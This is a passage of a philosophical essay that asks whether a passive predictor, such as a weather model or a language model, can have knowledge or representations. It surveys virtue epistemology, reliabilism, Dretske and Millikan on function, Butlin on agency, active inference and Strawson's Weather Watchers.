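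Collingwood admitted that someone who digs just to see what is there may learn something, but only because questions occur to him on the way, such as whether some black stuff is peat or the soil of a settlement. This makes his claim that learning requires questions hard to refute. If a labourer's spade strikes a wall and he learns that there is a wall, Collingwood can say that he must have wondered what he had hit.

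Collingwood opposed Oxford and Cambridge "realists" who talked as if knowing were simply apprehending a fact. He thought that questioning was one half of knowing and answering the other. He also argued that we cannot tell what a statement means, or whether it is true, until we know which question it was meant to answer. In his example, a car won't start, and the driver takes out a spark plug, sees that it sparks, and says "Number one plug is all right." This succeeds as an answer to "Is it because of number one plug?" but not to "Why won't my car go?"

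Irie (2009), in *A Proof of Collingwood's Thesis*, defends the part about meaning by appealing to focus, the element of a sentence that a speaker picks out from its alternatives. Someone who says "Bill likes JOHN" picks out John from the people Bill might like, while someone who says "BILL likes John" picks out Bill from the people who might like John. Irie argues that every statement has a focus, that its focus is part of its meaning, and that choosing one element over its alternatives always answers a question. Even if this is right, it applies only to statements, and a dog can know where its bowl is without stating anything.

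The part about truth is harder to defend. Beaney (2013), in *Collingwood's Critique of Oxbridge Realism*, points out that the realist John Cook Wilson had already noticed that "That building is the Bodleian" can answer either "What is that building?" or "Which building is the Bodleian?" Both answers are true if the speaker is pointing at the Bodleian and false if he is pointing at a pub, so what they have in common seems to be what matters for truth. Beaney thinks Collingwood was moving towards a theory of what people do with sentences, which doesn't compete with ordinary logic.

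Beaney also raises a problem about where questioning starts, similar to the one Popper raised for repetition. To ask whether a sherd is Flavian, a person must already understand what a sherd is. If she learned that by asking, she had to understand that earlier question too. So although questions can greatly extend her knowledge, at some point she must have had an understanding that did not come from answering one.

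### Competence and judgment

Virtue epistemologists shift attention from the inquiry to the knower's abilities. Ernest Sosa, who began this movement in 1980, compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can hit the target through luck rather than skill, as when one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt if it succeeds because of the archer's competence, and a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. He calls apt belief "animal knowledge".

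People can also have reflective knowledge, which involves a competent view of their own belief and how they came by it. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, notes that the mind can refer to itself subconsciously, so some reflection requires no conscious thought.

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa added an account of judgment. To judge that p is to affirm it in a deliberate attempt to get the matter right through competence. He uses an eye test to show how guessing differs. The letters get smaller until he is no longer confident that he can read them, but he keeps naming them because the optician wants an answer. Suppose that, without realising it, he gets a certain blurry row right every year. He is trying to name the correct letters, and his eyesight is reliable enough for him to succeed, but he isn't judging, because he takes himself to be guessing. Sosa allows that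 he has a sort of animal knowledge of the letters, but not the knowledge that a judgment would express.

Judgment clearly involves goals and something close to asking whether p, but animal knowledge need not involve either in the same sense. Sosa thinks a perceptual belief can aim at truth through its function, as a heart aims at pumping blood, without the believer intending anything. He therefore requires deliberate agency for the better grade of knowledge but not for the ordinary grade.

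### What the norms of inquiry govern

Jane Friedman has done much to bring inquiry back into epistemology by studying the norms that apply to people when they are trying to find something out. In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) she argued that nobody should inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. For example, someone who believes her keys are in the car shouldn't still be wondering where they are.

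The word "zetetic" in the title of Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020) comes from the Greek for seeking. The paper begins with a principle that seems hard to deny, that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means of doing so. Friedman then imagines trying to find out how many windows the Chrysler Building has by standing outside Grand Central Station and counting them for an hour. During that hour she could learn many other things by watching the crowd or drawing conclusions from what she already knows. Standard epistemic norms permit her to form a belief whenever she has excellent evidence for it, but if she keeps doing so, she will lose count. Friedman argues that the norms of inquiry are in tension with the usual norms of belief, and that philosophers may have to revise those norms of belief.

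Friedman's Grand Central example suggests that not all knowledge belongs to an inquiry. It presents a conflict because there is so much to know at Grand Central that has nothing to do with windows. If a tray of glasses crashes to the pavement behind Friedman, she will know that something has broken, even if she ought to have been concentrating on the windows. Her norms govern how people conduct an inquiry and when they form beliefs during one, but they don't imply that a person who knows something must have inquired into it.

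### The room that goes dark

In *Character in Epistemology*, Baehr (2006) gives the standard example of knowledge without inquiry. He is working at his desk late one night when the electricity fails and the room goes dark. He immediately believes that the lighting has changed. The belief comes over him regardless of what he wanted to know at the time, and it would be strange to deny that he knows.

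He aims this at Linda Zagzebski, who in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) required much more of a knower than Sosa does. For Zagzebski, intellectual virtues are good character traits, such as open-mindedness, carefulness and courage, and each involves a motive that ultimately comes from wanting the truth. She defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. To perform such an act, a person must have the right motive, do what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, and reach the truth because of both. This definition fits a medical researcher who patiently tracks down the gene for a disease, but it does not seem to fit a man who glances at a lamp and sees that it is on.

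Baehr suggests that Zagzebski might find a small virtue even here, since the man looked at the lamp because he wanted to know whether it was on. But the best explanation of why his belief is true is that his eyes work, not that he was curious. Zagzebski's own defence of perceptual knowledge was that a virtuous person trusts her senses unless she has a reason not to, because doing otherwise would be a kind of intellectual paranoia. Baehr replies that trusting one's eyes is merely sane. In any case, neither defence covers the power cut, because the man did not look at anything to find out about the light and did not decide to trust what he saw.

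It would be hard for Zagzebski to maintain that the man in the dark does not know. If his wife called up the stairs to ask whether his light had gone out too, he could tell her, and she would then know because he had told her. Baehr also told Philosophy News that a theory requiring virtues of character for knowledge would have to deny knowledge to small children and animals.

Virtue reliabilists such as Sosa and John Greco have an easier reply, because they count eyesight and memory among the intellectual virtues. The man's belief is true because of his visual competence, so it is apt, and he has animal knowledge. If he then considers whether the power has really failed or he has only knocked out the plug, he can go on to make a judgment. This reply handles the example by giving up the claim that a knower must want or ask anything.

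Conscientious inquiry doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Baehr imagines a scholar who has good evidence that a man wrote a certain medieval text. Wanting to be objective, he consults his colleagues, who have recently fallen under the influence of a thinker who holds that men are incapable of mystical experience. They tell him confidently that the author was a woman. He is humble and open-minded enough to believe them, and by chance they are right. He has inquired with good motives and reached the truth as a result, but he doesn't know that a woman wrote the text. A defender of Zagzebski could say that he should also have shown independence of mind, but he would then have kept his original belief, which was well supported but false.

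A pragmatist might instead point out that the power cut surprised the man. He must have expected the light to stay on, and the darkness made him ask what had happened. Both points are plausible, but he knew it was dark before he asked the question. The expectation matters more, because it gives him the point of view that Popper's argument about similarity requires. He had also been asking questions for years, and may have learned what a power cut is that way. His case proves that a person can know a particular thing without having inquired into it, but not that a creature that had never inquired into anything could know it too.

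### Reliable processes and information

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gives the best-known theory that leaves inquiry out. Goldman observed that we think badly of beliefs that come from wishful thinking or hasty generalisation, and well of beliefs that come from good eyesight or clear memory. He explained the difference by how often such beliefs are true. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. To deal with evidence that the believer ignores, he added that she is not justified if another reliable process was available to her and using it as well would have led her to give up the belief.

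Knowledge also requires the ability to tell the truth from the relevant alternatives. In 1976 Goldman discussed a man who drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn, unaware that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look like barns from the road. His eyesight is as good as ever, but he doesn't know that he has seen a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a façade.

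A familiar problem for Goldman's theory is deciding which process produced a belief. A driver who recognises a barn at dusk is using vision, and also vision in poor light, and these differ in reliability. The problem is acute with a language model. When it completes "The capital of Hungary is", we can describe the process as continuing text, which often produces falsehoods because so much text is false or fictional, or as completing sentences about European capitals, which a good model almost always gets right. The theory gives different results for these descriptions, and philosophers have not agreed on how to choose between them.

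Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) sets a stricter standard. He defined information by means of probability. Suppose that a signal r reaches someone who already knows certain things, k, about the source s. The signal carries the information that s is F when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

For Dretske, a signal carries the information that s is F if it makes it certain that s is F and what the person already knew did not. He then defined perceptual knowledge by saying that a person knows that s is F if and only if the information that s is F causes, or causally sustains, her belief that s is F. Neither definition mentions a question. Suppose a driver looking for the clock glances at her fuel gauge and sees the needle on "empty". If the needle points there only when the tank is empty, she knows the tank is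 empty.

Dretske demanded certainty so that information would survive being passed on. If a signal carries the information that a second event occurred, and that event carries the information that a third did, the signal should also carry the information that the third occurred. He called this the xerox principle, after the photocopier. Suppose a probability of 95% were enough, and a message passes through ten people, each of whom independently has a 95% chance of repeating it faithfully. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, although every link met the standard.

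The xerox principle helps a passive predictor, because information that a chemist gained by asking a question and running an experiment could travel through textbooks into a network that asked nothing. But Dretske's definition of information requires certainty, which is demanding. After training, the weather predictor gives a probability of 0.8 that a wet day will follow a wet day. Today's rain therefore does not carry the information that it will rain tomorrow, and the predictor could at best know that rain is likely. Dretske softened the requirement by excluding possibilities that are not genuine in the circumstances, such as an intruder tampering with the fuel gauge. Written text is less dependable than a gauge, since writers quite often make mistakes or lie. On a strict reading of Dretske, a network would learn few facts from text, and people would learn few from newspapers.

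### Kornblith's animals

Hilary Kornblith also explains knowledge by reliability, but he brings needs back into the account. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he proposed studying knowledge as a chemist studies gold, by examining samples instead of our concept of it. Scientists who study animal behaviour already find it useful to say that animals know things. One of Kornblith's examples is the piping plover, a small bird that nests on beaches. When a predator approaches, the plover walks away from its nest, dragging a wing as if it were broken, and watches whether the predator follows.

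We can explain what a plover did one morning by what it wanted and believed, and a true belief serves this explanation as well as knowledge would. But biologists also want to explain how plovers come to have abilities that let them deal with predators generation after generation. Kornblith argues that this requires supposing that the birds' beliefs come from reliable capacities. He concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief of a sort that helps an animal act to meet its biological needs, and that natural selection preserved the capacities that produce it because of this contribution.

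Plovers need not ask questions in Peirce's sense, and nobody expects them to give reasons. But they have goals, at least in the minimal sense that their behaviour serves their needs. If knowledge requires such goals, a passive predictor has no knowledge, because none of its predictions help it feed itself or escape.

The link to an animal's needs is probably not essential to knowledge, though. Kornblith explains well why animals have reliable capacities, but his explanation leaves open whether other things could have them for other reasons. The weather predictor's training can explain its reliability without any mention of needs of its own. Kornblith could reply that the predictor then belongs to a different natural kind. If so, the dispute is partly about whether scientists would find it more useful to group the predictor with the plover or apart from it, and evidence about plovers alone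 cannot settle that.

### The thermometer and Mr Truetemp

A good thermometer is reliable too. When it reads 20 degrees, it almost always is 20 degrees, but nobody thinks the thermometer knows this. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong nevertheless used it in 1973 as a model of perceptual knowledge. He held that a perceptual belief amounts to knowledge when a law of nature connects it to the fact, as a law connects the height of the mercury to the temperature. The thermometer does not refute him, or Goldman or Dretske, because they all require a belief. A thermometer cannot distinguish the temperature from the height of its own mercury, and cannot put its reading to any use, such as concluding that the butter will soften. (Dretske later tried to explain what makes an internal state a representation by appealing to its function.)

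In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer used a thought experiment to test whether reliability is enough for knowledge. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but never checks his thoughts against a thermometer. One day he correctly believes that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer held that he doesn't know this, since he has no idea why he should be right.

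Zagzebski reacted similarly to Greco's case of a person who almost never makes mistakes about certain subjects, although he is neither careful nor open-minded. Baehr compares him to a savant who has no sense of how he reaches his answers. Greco thought this person has knowledge, but Zagzebski replied that "machine-like reliability" is not sufficient for knowledge. Baehr concludes that the case has limited force against her because people's intuitions about it conflict.

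Intuitions about Mr Truetemp are not very stable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were more willing to say he knows the temperature after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing after reading about someone who clearly had it. The intuition alone is therefore a poor basis for rejecting reliabilism, though Lehrer may still be right.

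Goldman can also agree with Lehrer without giving up his theory. Mr Truetemp is an adult who knows that people can't normally tell the temperature to the degree. If he had thought about this, he would have distrusted his odd new thoughts until he had checked them, so he fails Goldman's condition about ignored evidence. A species that was born with a temperature-sensing organ and used it all its life would have no such reason for doubt. Its members would seem to know the temperature much as we know that a room is dark. Mr Truetemp's case may therefore trouble us because he ignores a reason for doubt.

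Wilfrid Sellars held that knowledge requires more than reliability. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that when we say someone knows something, we are not just describing her state but placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and are answerable for it. A parrot could learn to squawk "green" whenever it saw something green, but on this view it would not know that the thing was green. For a person's "This is green" to express knowledge, it must be a reliable sign that something green is there, and she must know that it is a reliable sign.

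Sellars's standard seems to make it impossible to start. A child can't know that her reports of green are reliable unless she has already observed some green things, and by that standard she couldn't have known they were green. Sellars replied that she need not have known it at the time. She first acquires the habit of saying "green" in the right circumstances, and once she has learned enough to understand what her reports indicate, she can cite those earlier occasions as evidence that her reports are reliable. So even Sellars allowed that a learner could acquire its responses with little understanding.

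Sellars's requirement still excludes infants and plovers, which is a serious objection to it. The objection is weaker if he was describing only the knowledge we expect of people who make claims to one another. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Peirce and Sellars to argue that the outputs of language models are not knowledge, because the models lack reflective regulation and normative commitment. A model can give reasons when asked, so the dispute is about whether it is committed to anything it outputs.

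### Which theories a passive predictor could satisfy

Dewey's definition of knowledge excludes a passive predictor unless someone else's inquiry can count, and Zagzebski's excludes it because it has no motive. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt Zagzebski's definition to language models by requiring that only truthfulness motivates the model's belief, though they acknowledge that how to test for this is an open question. Kornblith's account excludes any predictor without needs. Sellars would count a predictor as knowing if it could give reasons and stand by them, even if it had learned passively. Peirce and Friedman do not settle the question, because their claims concern how inquiry works and how people should conduct it.

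Goldman, Dretske and Sosa could all accept that a passive predictor has knowledge. Goldman would require a process that reliably produces truths about the subject and can distinguish them from the relevant alternatives, and he would require that the predictor not have ignored contrary evidence. Dretske would require that information reach the predictor without loss and cause its belief. For what Sosa calls animal knowledge, the predictor would have to be right because of its competence, and its function would have to be to get things right.

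Sosa's condition is harder for a language model to meet than for the weather predictor. A system that predicts the weather well is right about the weather, at least more often than chance. But a language model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet with another falsehood about the earth may have predicted the text perfectly. Its training selected for accuracy about text, which coincides with accuracy about the world only where the text is accurate. It might therefore have apt beliefs about what people write before it has any about the shape of the earth. All three philosophers also hold that knowledge requires belief, and reliability doesn't guarantee that the model has beliefs.

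## Whether a mind must act or have needs to represent the world

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be mistaken, whereas a mere correlation cannot. Smoke carries information about fire, but if a theatre audience take smoke from a stage machine as a sign of fire, the mistake lies in their belief. A network whose inner states only correlated with things would therefore have no beliefs, and by Goldman's, Dretske's or Sosa's standards it would know nothing, however well it predicted. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that a correlation becomes a representation only in a being that acts, or only in one that has needs.

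### Seeing as a skill of movement

The eyes and ears both send signals to the brain as nerve impulses, yet seeing is very different from hearing. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argued that nothing about the impulses themselves explains the difference. They compared the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The engineers can no longer make sense of the screens and dials, but they can press each lever, watch what changes on the panel, and work out which lights belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms.

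O'Regan and Noë use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the rules that connect movements with changes in sensation. When a person blinks, the input from her eyes goes blank but the input from her ears doesn't. When she walks forward, the image on her retina expands. Other rules depend on the object she is looking at. If her eye moves along a long straight line, the same light-sensitive cells stay on the line, so the pattern of stimulation doesn't change, but it changes drastically if her eye moves off the line. This would be true even if her optic nerve were scrambled, so her brain could detect straightness without first working out how its nerves encode a picture.

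From this they concluded that seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings, which requires a practical mastery of these rules. A person can use this mastery while barely moving. Someone who holds a bottle without moving her hand has little sensation in it, but she feels that she is holding a whole bottle because she is ready for what she would feel if her hand slid up to the neck. If they are right, a system that has never moved cannot see, no matter how many photographs it has received.

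The philosopher Ned Block objected to Noë's later version of the theory, arguing that movement might help cause the ability to see without being part of what seeing is. Similarly, someone may need lessons to learn French, but the lessons are not part of speaking it. Another question is whether the learner has to make the movements. If a man carries a camera around a house, and a recorder stores its movements alongside its pictures, a system could learn many of the same rules from the recording without having moved anything. O'Regan and Noë say that we learn an object's shape from how it looks when it moves relative to us, as well as when we move. Whether animals and people have to produce the movements themselves is an empirical question, which experimenters have studied with kittens and with people who look at things while paralysed.

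In this theory, what counts as mastery also depends on what a system is for, but that purpose need not be the perceiver's own. One of O'Regan and Noë's examples of mastery is a missile's guidance system, which adjusts to the way its target shifts and shrinks in its sights. They point out that if the same system were a funfair attraction, making scary lunges might be the correct behavior. In both cases, the system's owners decide its purpose.

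### The bacterium and the sugar

A being that knows a lot has to work out which parts of its knowledge matter at the moment. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that moving the battery will not change the colour of the walls. Telling the robot to ignore irrelevant facts does not help if it has to examine each fact to find out whether it is relevant. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) argues that living things avoid this difficulty because they perceive their surroundings in terms of their needs from the start.

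Enactivism, a view that Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson developed, holds that things have meaning only for a being that must keep itself in existence. A cell's membrane, for example, holds in the molecules whose reactions rebuild the membrane. Each process depends on others in the cell, and if they stop, the cell falls apart. Enactivists call this kind of organisation autonomy. They also require adaptivity, the ability of a being to change its relation to its surroundings before conditions there become fatal.

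Their usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on the whole it moves towards the sugar. Sugar is food only for something that, like the bacterium, can use it to keep itself going. On this view, even a bacterium has a perspective from which things are good or bad, which a machine that does not have to keep itself going lacks.

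The argument assumes that a standard of success must come from the system itself and not from an observer, and that only a being that can perish has such a standard. Even if both assumptions are true, the standard they provide is survival, which is different from truth. A mouse that takes every rustle for a cat will be wrong nearly every time and may live longer because of it. The bacterium's need for sugar also doesn't explain how an astronomer can have a false belief about the number of Neptune's moons. Kiverstein and colleagues note that many human desires come from social and cultural life instead of biological need. Such a desire may explain why the astronomer cares about the number, but it doesn't make one number right and another wrong.

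Enactivists have also relaxed the requirement of life. Engineers have found it hard to build a robot that produces and maintains its own body, so Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed in 2003 to build robots whose patterns of movement sustain themselves, much as a habit lasts only while someone keeps it up. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that such patterns could ground values and goals much as a metabolism does. If so, a being need not be alive, but it must act and have something at stake, so a passive predictor would still not qualify.

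The behaviour of *E. coli* raises a problem for the view that representing the world depends on present needs. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium also swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use. If this counts as a mistake, that is presumably because its receptors evolved by leading its ancestors to food. That explanation relies on the history of the receptors, and it would apply equally to a part of something that had no needs.

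### How a signal acquires a job

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske explained error in terms of a system's history. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank because its function is to indicate the fuel level, but it has this function only because engineers gave it one. Dretske thought an animal's inner states could acquire functions without an engineer, through the animal's own learning.

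*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste good, and learns to peck when its visual system is in this state. The state now controls the pecking, partly because it correlates with red pellets, and so for Dretske it has come to represent them. If someone then paints a pebble red, the bird will peck at it, and its visual state will misrepresent the pebble as a red pellet.

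Dretske required learning because he wanted what a state represents to help explain what the animal does. A thermostat also has an inner state that correlates with the temperature and switches on the heating, but a designer made that connection. Evolution made the similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Dretske could reply that otherwise plants and thermostats would have thoughts, but Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying without further justification.

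A passive predictor may have representations even if a state has to control behaviour to represent anything. Butlin shows that Dretske's conditions are easier to meet than they look. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigned photographs to a thousand categories. For each training picture, the training procedure compared AlexNet's answer with the correct label and adjusted the connections inside it. Suppose that one pattern of activity occurs mostly when the picture shows a panda. Training will preserve the connections that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda" because the pattern correlates with pandas. So AlexNet, like the bird, learns to produce an output in response to a state that indicates something.

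The same reasoning applies to a network that predicts text, because training strengthens the inner states that lead to good predictions. It is hard to see how requiring an output to move a body would help explain how a state can be wrong, though one could object that a label or a predicted word is not behaviour. Dretske wrote in 1993 that artificial intelligence was impossible because intelligence must come from learning, and nothing artificial could come from learning, although he had mentioned learning in artificial networks five years earlier.

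Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory explains a signal's content more by what uses the signal than by what produces it. The content depends on the system that uses the signal and on the conditions under which that system's response has been useful. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving has helped beavers to survive only when there was danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Her theory explains the nervous mouse better than Dretske's does, since it allows a state to represent a cat without reliably correlating with cats.

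On Millikan's theory, a forecast has content if something uses it. The obvious users of a weather forecast are farmers and sailors, and if they are the relevant users, the forecast gets its meaning through them, as the fuel gauge does through its users. But one part of a network may also use what another part produces. If an early layer registers that a sentence is about the past, and later layers use this to predict the form of a verb, then training has preserved the early state because of what the later layers do with it. The later layers are then the user, though they are only a mechanism with a function. Millikan's examples are biological, and she might doubt that training is enough like natural selection, but her theory does not obviously require the user to want anything.

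A more general objection applies to every theory that makes thought depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact replica of him. The replica would walk home, greet his friends and seem to see them. Yet it has no history of learning or selection, so on these theories it would have no thoughts. Many philosophers find this conclusion unbelievable. Defenders of these theories accept it and point out that we have never met such a creature. Unlike the replica, a copied network does have a history, because an engineer copied its connections from a trained network.

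### Butlin's line between classifiers and agents

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions cannot be a complete account of agency, because AlexNet satisfies them and nobody would naturally call it an agent. AlexNet performs a function, but a heart does too without being an agent. He compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning.

AlexNet's trainers told it the correct answer to every picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN saw only the screen and the change in its score. Its moves also affected what appeared on the screen afterwards, so it could do well only by learning which moves led to good positions. It estimated the value of each action *a* in each situation *s*, written Q(*s*, *a*), and corrected the estimate according to an error:

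$$\text{error} = R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available in it, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game offers a choice between a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the game, and a key, which is worth nothing but opens a chest worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system adds half of each error to the old estimate. In the first game it happens to take the key. The error is zero, so nothing changes. It then opens the chest, the error is 10, and its estimate for the chest rises to 5. When it takes the key in the second game, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never go above 1, so the system will now prefer the key. The key itself earns no points, but its estimate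 now reflects the value of the chest.

Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and makes it his criterion for agency. An agent must have learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to how they affect later inputs and rewards. He therefore doesn't count a system as an agent if it only learns which of several slot machines pays best, since pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. He also excludes a program that plans perfectly with a map its programmers supplied, since the program hasn't learned anything.

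Butlin's treatment of imitators is more controversial. Someone could record every move of an expert game-player and train a classifier to give the same move in the same situation. The classifier would take the key only because the label for that situation was "key". Butlin concludes that the classifier is not an agent, although it plays identically to the expert, because its own learning was never sensitive to what the key was for. A critic could reply that the reason for taking the key still explains the classifier's move, because it explains the expert's move, which the classifier copies. Butlin accepts that this reason explains the training data, but he thinks an agent's own learning or reasoning must respond to it.

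He draws the same conclusion about language models trained only to predict the next word. During training, the words such a model predicted did not become part of its input, so it could not have learned to choose one word to make a later one possible. That happens only when the model writes text, which makes it look like a player whose moves affect the game.

Even if Butlin is right, his argument limits which systems count as agents, not which can represent things. He allows that training gives functions to features of a network whether or not the network has a goal. He takes this from Nicholas Shea, who argued in 2018 that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can ground functions, and used such functions to explain representation. If we combine their views, AlexNet may represent pandas without having any goals.

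### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers connect prediction with action more closely. They start from the fact that an animal has to stay within certain limits to survive. A human body, for example, is usually at about 37°C and hardly ever at 10°C. The surprisal of an outcome is −log *p*, where *p* is its probability, so a temperature of 10°C has a very high surprisal. A passive predictor's loss is a sum of this same quantity. Since an animal cannot calculate its surprisal directly, Friston proposed that it keeps a related quantity, free energy, low. Free energy is normally at least as large as surprisal.

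In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, Bruineberg describes three ways an animal can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations. It can revise its estimate of the present situation, improve its general model of the world, or act so that its sensations fit its predictions. Friston uses the term "active inference" for the process that includes action. A passive predictor can use only the first two methods.

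Bruineberg argues that this kind of action requires more than accurate prediction. A man standing under a scalding shower could predict his sensations perfectly by concluding that the water is too hot and will go on burning him. An honest scientist would accept this conclusion because all the evidence supports it. The man turns the tap because his nervous system assigns a very low probability to being burnt, and he acts to make his sensations match that expectation. Bruineberg therefore compares the brain to a crooked scientist who is determined to prove the theory "I am alive". In this account, the body's needs act as expectations that the brain does not revise to fit the evidence.

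The best-known objection to this theory is that an animal could avoid prediction errors by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. It would predict darkness and always be right. Animals do not behave like this, so it seems they must want something other than successful predictions.

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* distinguishes two replies to the dark room problem that other writers have treated as one. The older reply is that animals optimistically expect to be fed and to come across new things, so a dark room would soon produce large errors as they grew hungry and nothing happened. Colin Klein objected that such expectations have to be both persistent and flexible. If a thirsty woman predicts that she will drink, the prediction has to survive the evidence that she is not drinking, or she will give it up instead of going to the tap. But if she learns that the water is contaminated,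 she should give it up at once. With predictions alone, she would need an enormous number of exceptions prepared in advance, so it is simpler to say that she no longer wants the water.

The newer reply gives each possible plan, π, a score known as expected free energy, and says that the animal chooses the plan with the lowest score. In one common form it is

$$G(\pi) = -\,(\text{expected information gain}) - \mathbb{E}[\log p_C(o)]$$

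where the last term is the average, over the outcomes *o* that the plan might have, of the logarithm of a number that is higher for preferred outcomes. Someone who already knows that a dark room is empty learns nothing by staying in it and gets nothing to eat, so both terms count against staying. The trouble is that the preferences now do the work of desires. Junker and colleagues point out that a creature of this kind can believe that it is in one state while wanting to be in another. They conclude that supporters of the theory must choose between explaining everything by prediction and explaining why animals act.

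The dispute bears more on motivation than on representation. A man in a shower that is too hot needs more than prediction to make him get out, but he has to represent the water as too hot before his refusal to accept it can help him. The mathematics of active inference also applies to things without minds. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that two pendulums swinging in time can be described as if each were inferring the other's state. They reserve the term "adaptive active inference" for systems that select actions by their expected consequences, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food.

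A passive predictor has no dark-room problem because it cannot choose its data. A language model in pretraining would have a much lower loss if it could restrict itself to pages that repeat a single word, but it has to reduce its loss on whatever its trainers supply. In this respect, the lack of agency helps it learn, since a system that selected its own data to keep its errors low might learn very little.

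### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson directly challenged the view that minds depend on action in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagined intelligent creatures called the Weather Watchers, who are "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). Like people, they can feel, think, and have beliefs and desires. They hope for sunshine and dread heavy rain, but they have no limbs or muscles and can do nothing about either. Michael Dummett had earlier imagined intelligent trees in a similar position to ask whether they could have the idea of a cause.

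Strawson's main target was the view that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it, which is false if the Weather Watchers are possible. Its defenders can answer that the creatures would bring out the sun if they could, so they have the disposition even though nothing ever triggers it. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if we may imagine any abilities we like, then everyone who wants something would bring it about if she could, and we learn nothing about her from the claim that desires involve dispositions. Ordinary people also have wishes that no action could fulfil, such as the wish that last summer had been drier.

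It is also possible to act without caring about the action or its results. In their book *In Praise of Desire*, which *thought experiments on desire* (2018) discusses, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder compare the Weather Watchers, who care but don't act, with a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds. He doesn't value turning them on or anything that results from it, such as hearing the news.

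A sceptic may suspect that Strawson has declared his creatures to have beliefs without showing that anything could make their thoughts be about rain. Dretske would ask what behaviour their inner states had been recruited to control. Natural selection could hardly have favoured their thoughts if those thoughts never affected how long they lived or how many offspring they had. These objections are serious, but they are weaker if a state can acquire its function from its effects on other thoughts. A Weather Watcher who sees dark clouds, expects rain, and finds that none falls could learn, much as a predictor does, to expect rain less often when she sees such clouds.

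Strawson was concerned with action that other people can observe, and did not deny the Weather Watchers mental actions such as doing arithmetic in their heads. So although they cannot intervene in the world, they may still have other sorts of agency. A Weather Watcher could select data by attending to the clouds in the west and ignoring those in the east, and she could wonder whether the wind was changing. She has wants, but no plans to act on them. If another creature could read her thoughts, it might reasonably ask what reason she had to expect rain. The example therefore supports the case for a passive predictor less than it first seems to.

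Suppose we also take away her interest in the weather. She no longer minds or wonders whether it rains, but she still sees the clouds and still expects rain when they are dark. At any one moment this is ordinary. A man reading indoors may notice that it has begun to rain and not care. It is harder to imagine never having cared about anything. She would have no reason to attend to the clouds rather than the grass, but her senses might be built to respond more strongly to moving shapes in the sky than to anything else, just as the width of a slot is enough to make a coin-sorting machine sensitive to diameter.

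Strawson might not accept that her thoughts and perceptions could remain exactly as before. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley reports that Strawson ties wanting closely to pleasant and unpleasant experience, but complains that he gives hardly any argument for the connection. Experience itself matters most to Strawson, though. He describes machines that sort circles from squares, starting with one that simply lets the shapes drop through a round hole and a square hole. He holds that however sophisticated such a machine becomes, it has no mental properties if it has no experience. He acknowledges that he is expounding an intuition rather than arguing for it.

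If the indifferent Weather Watcher still sees the sky, Strawson can count her as having a mind. If we remove her experience too, he will say that only a mechanism is left. Dretske and Millikan could allow that the mechanism still represents rain, provided it had the right history. They disagree with Strawson here about whether representation requires experience, not about action or caring. A person who doubts that a passive predictor has beliefs may be doubting that it has experiences, and giving it a body or a goal would not obviously remove that doubt.

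### Whether agency has to be learned

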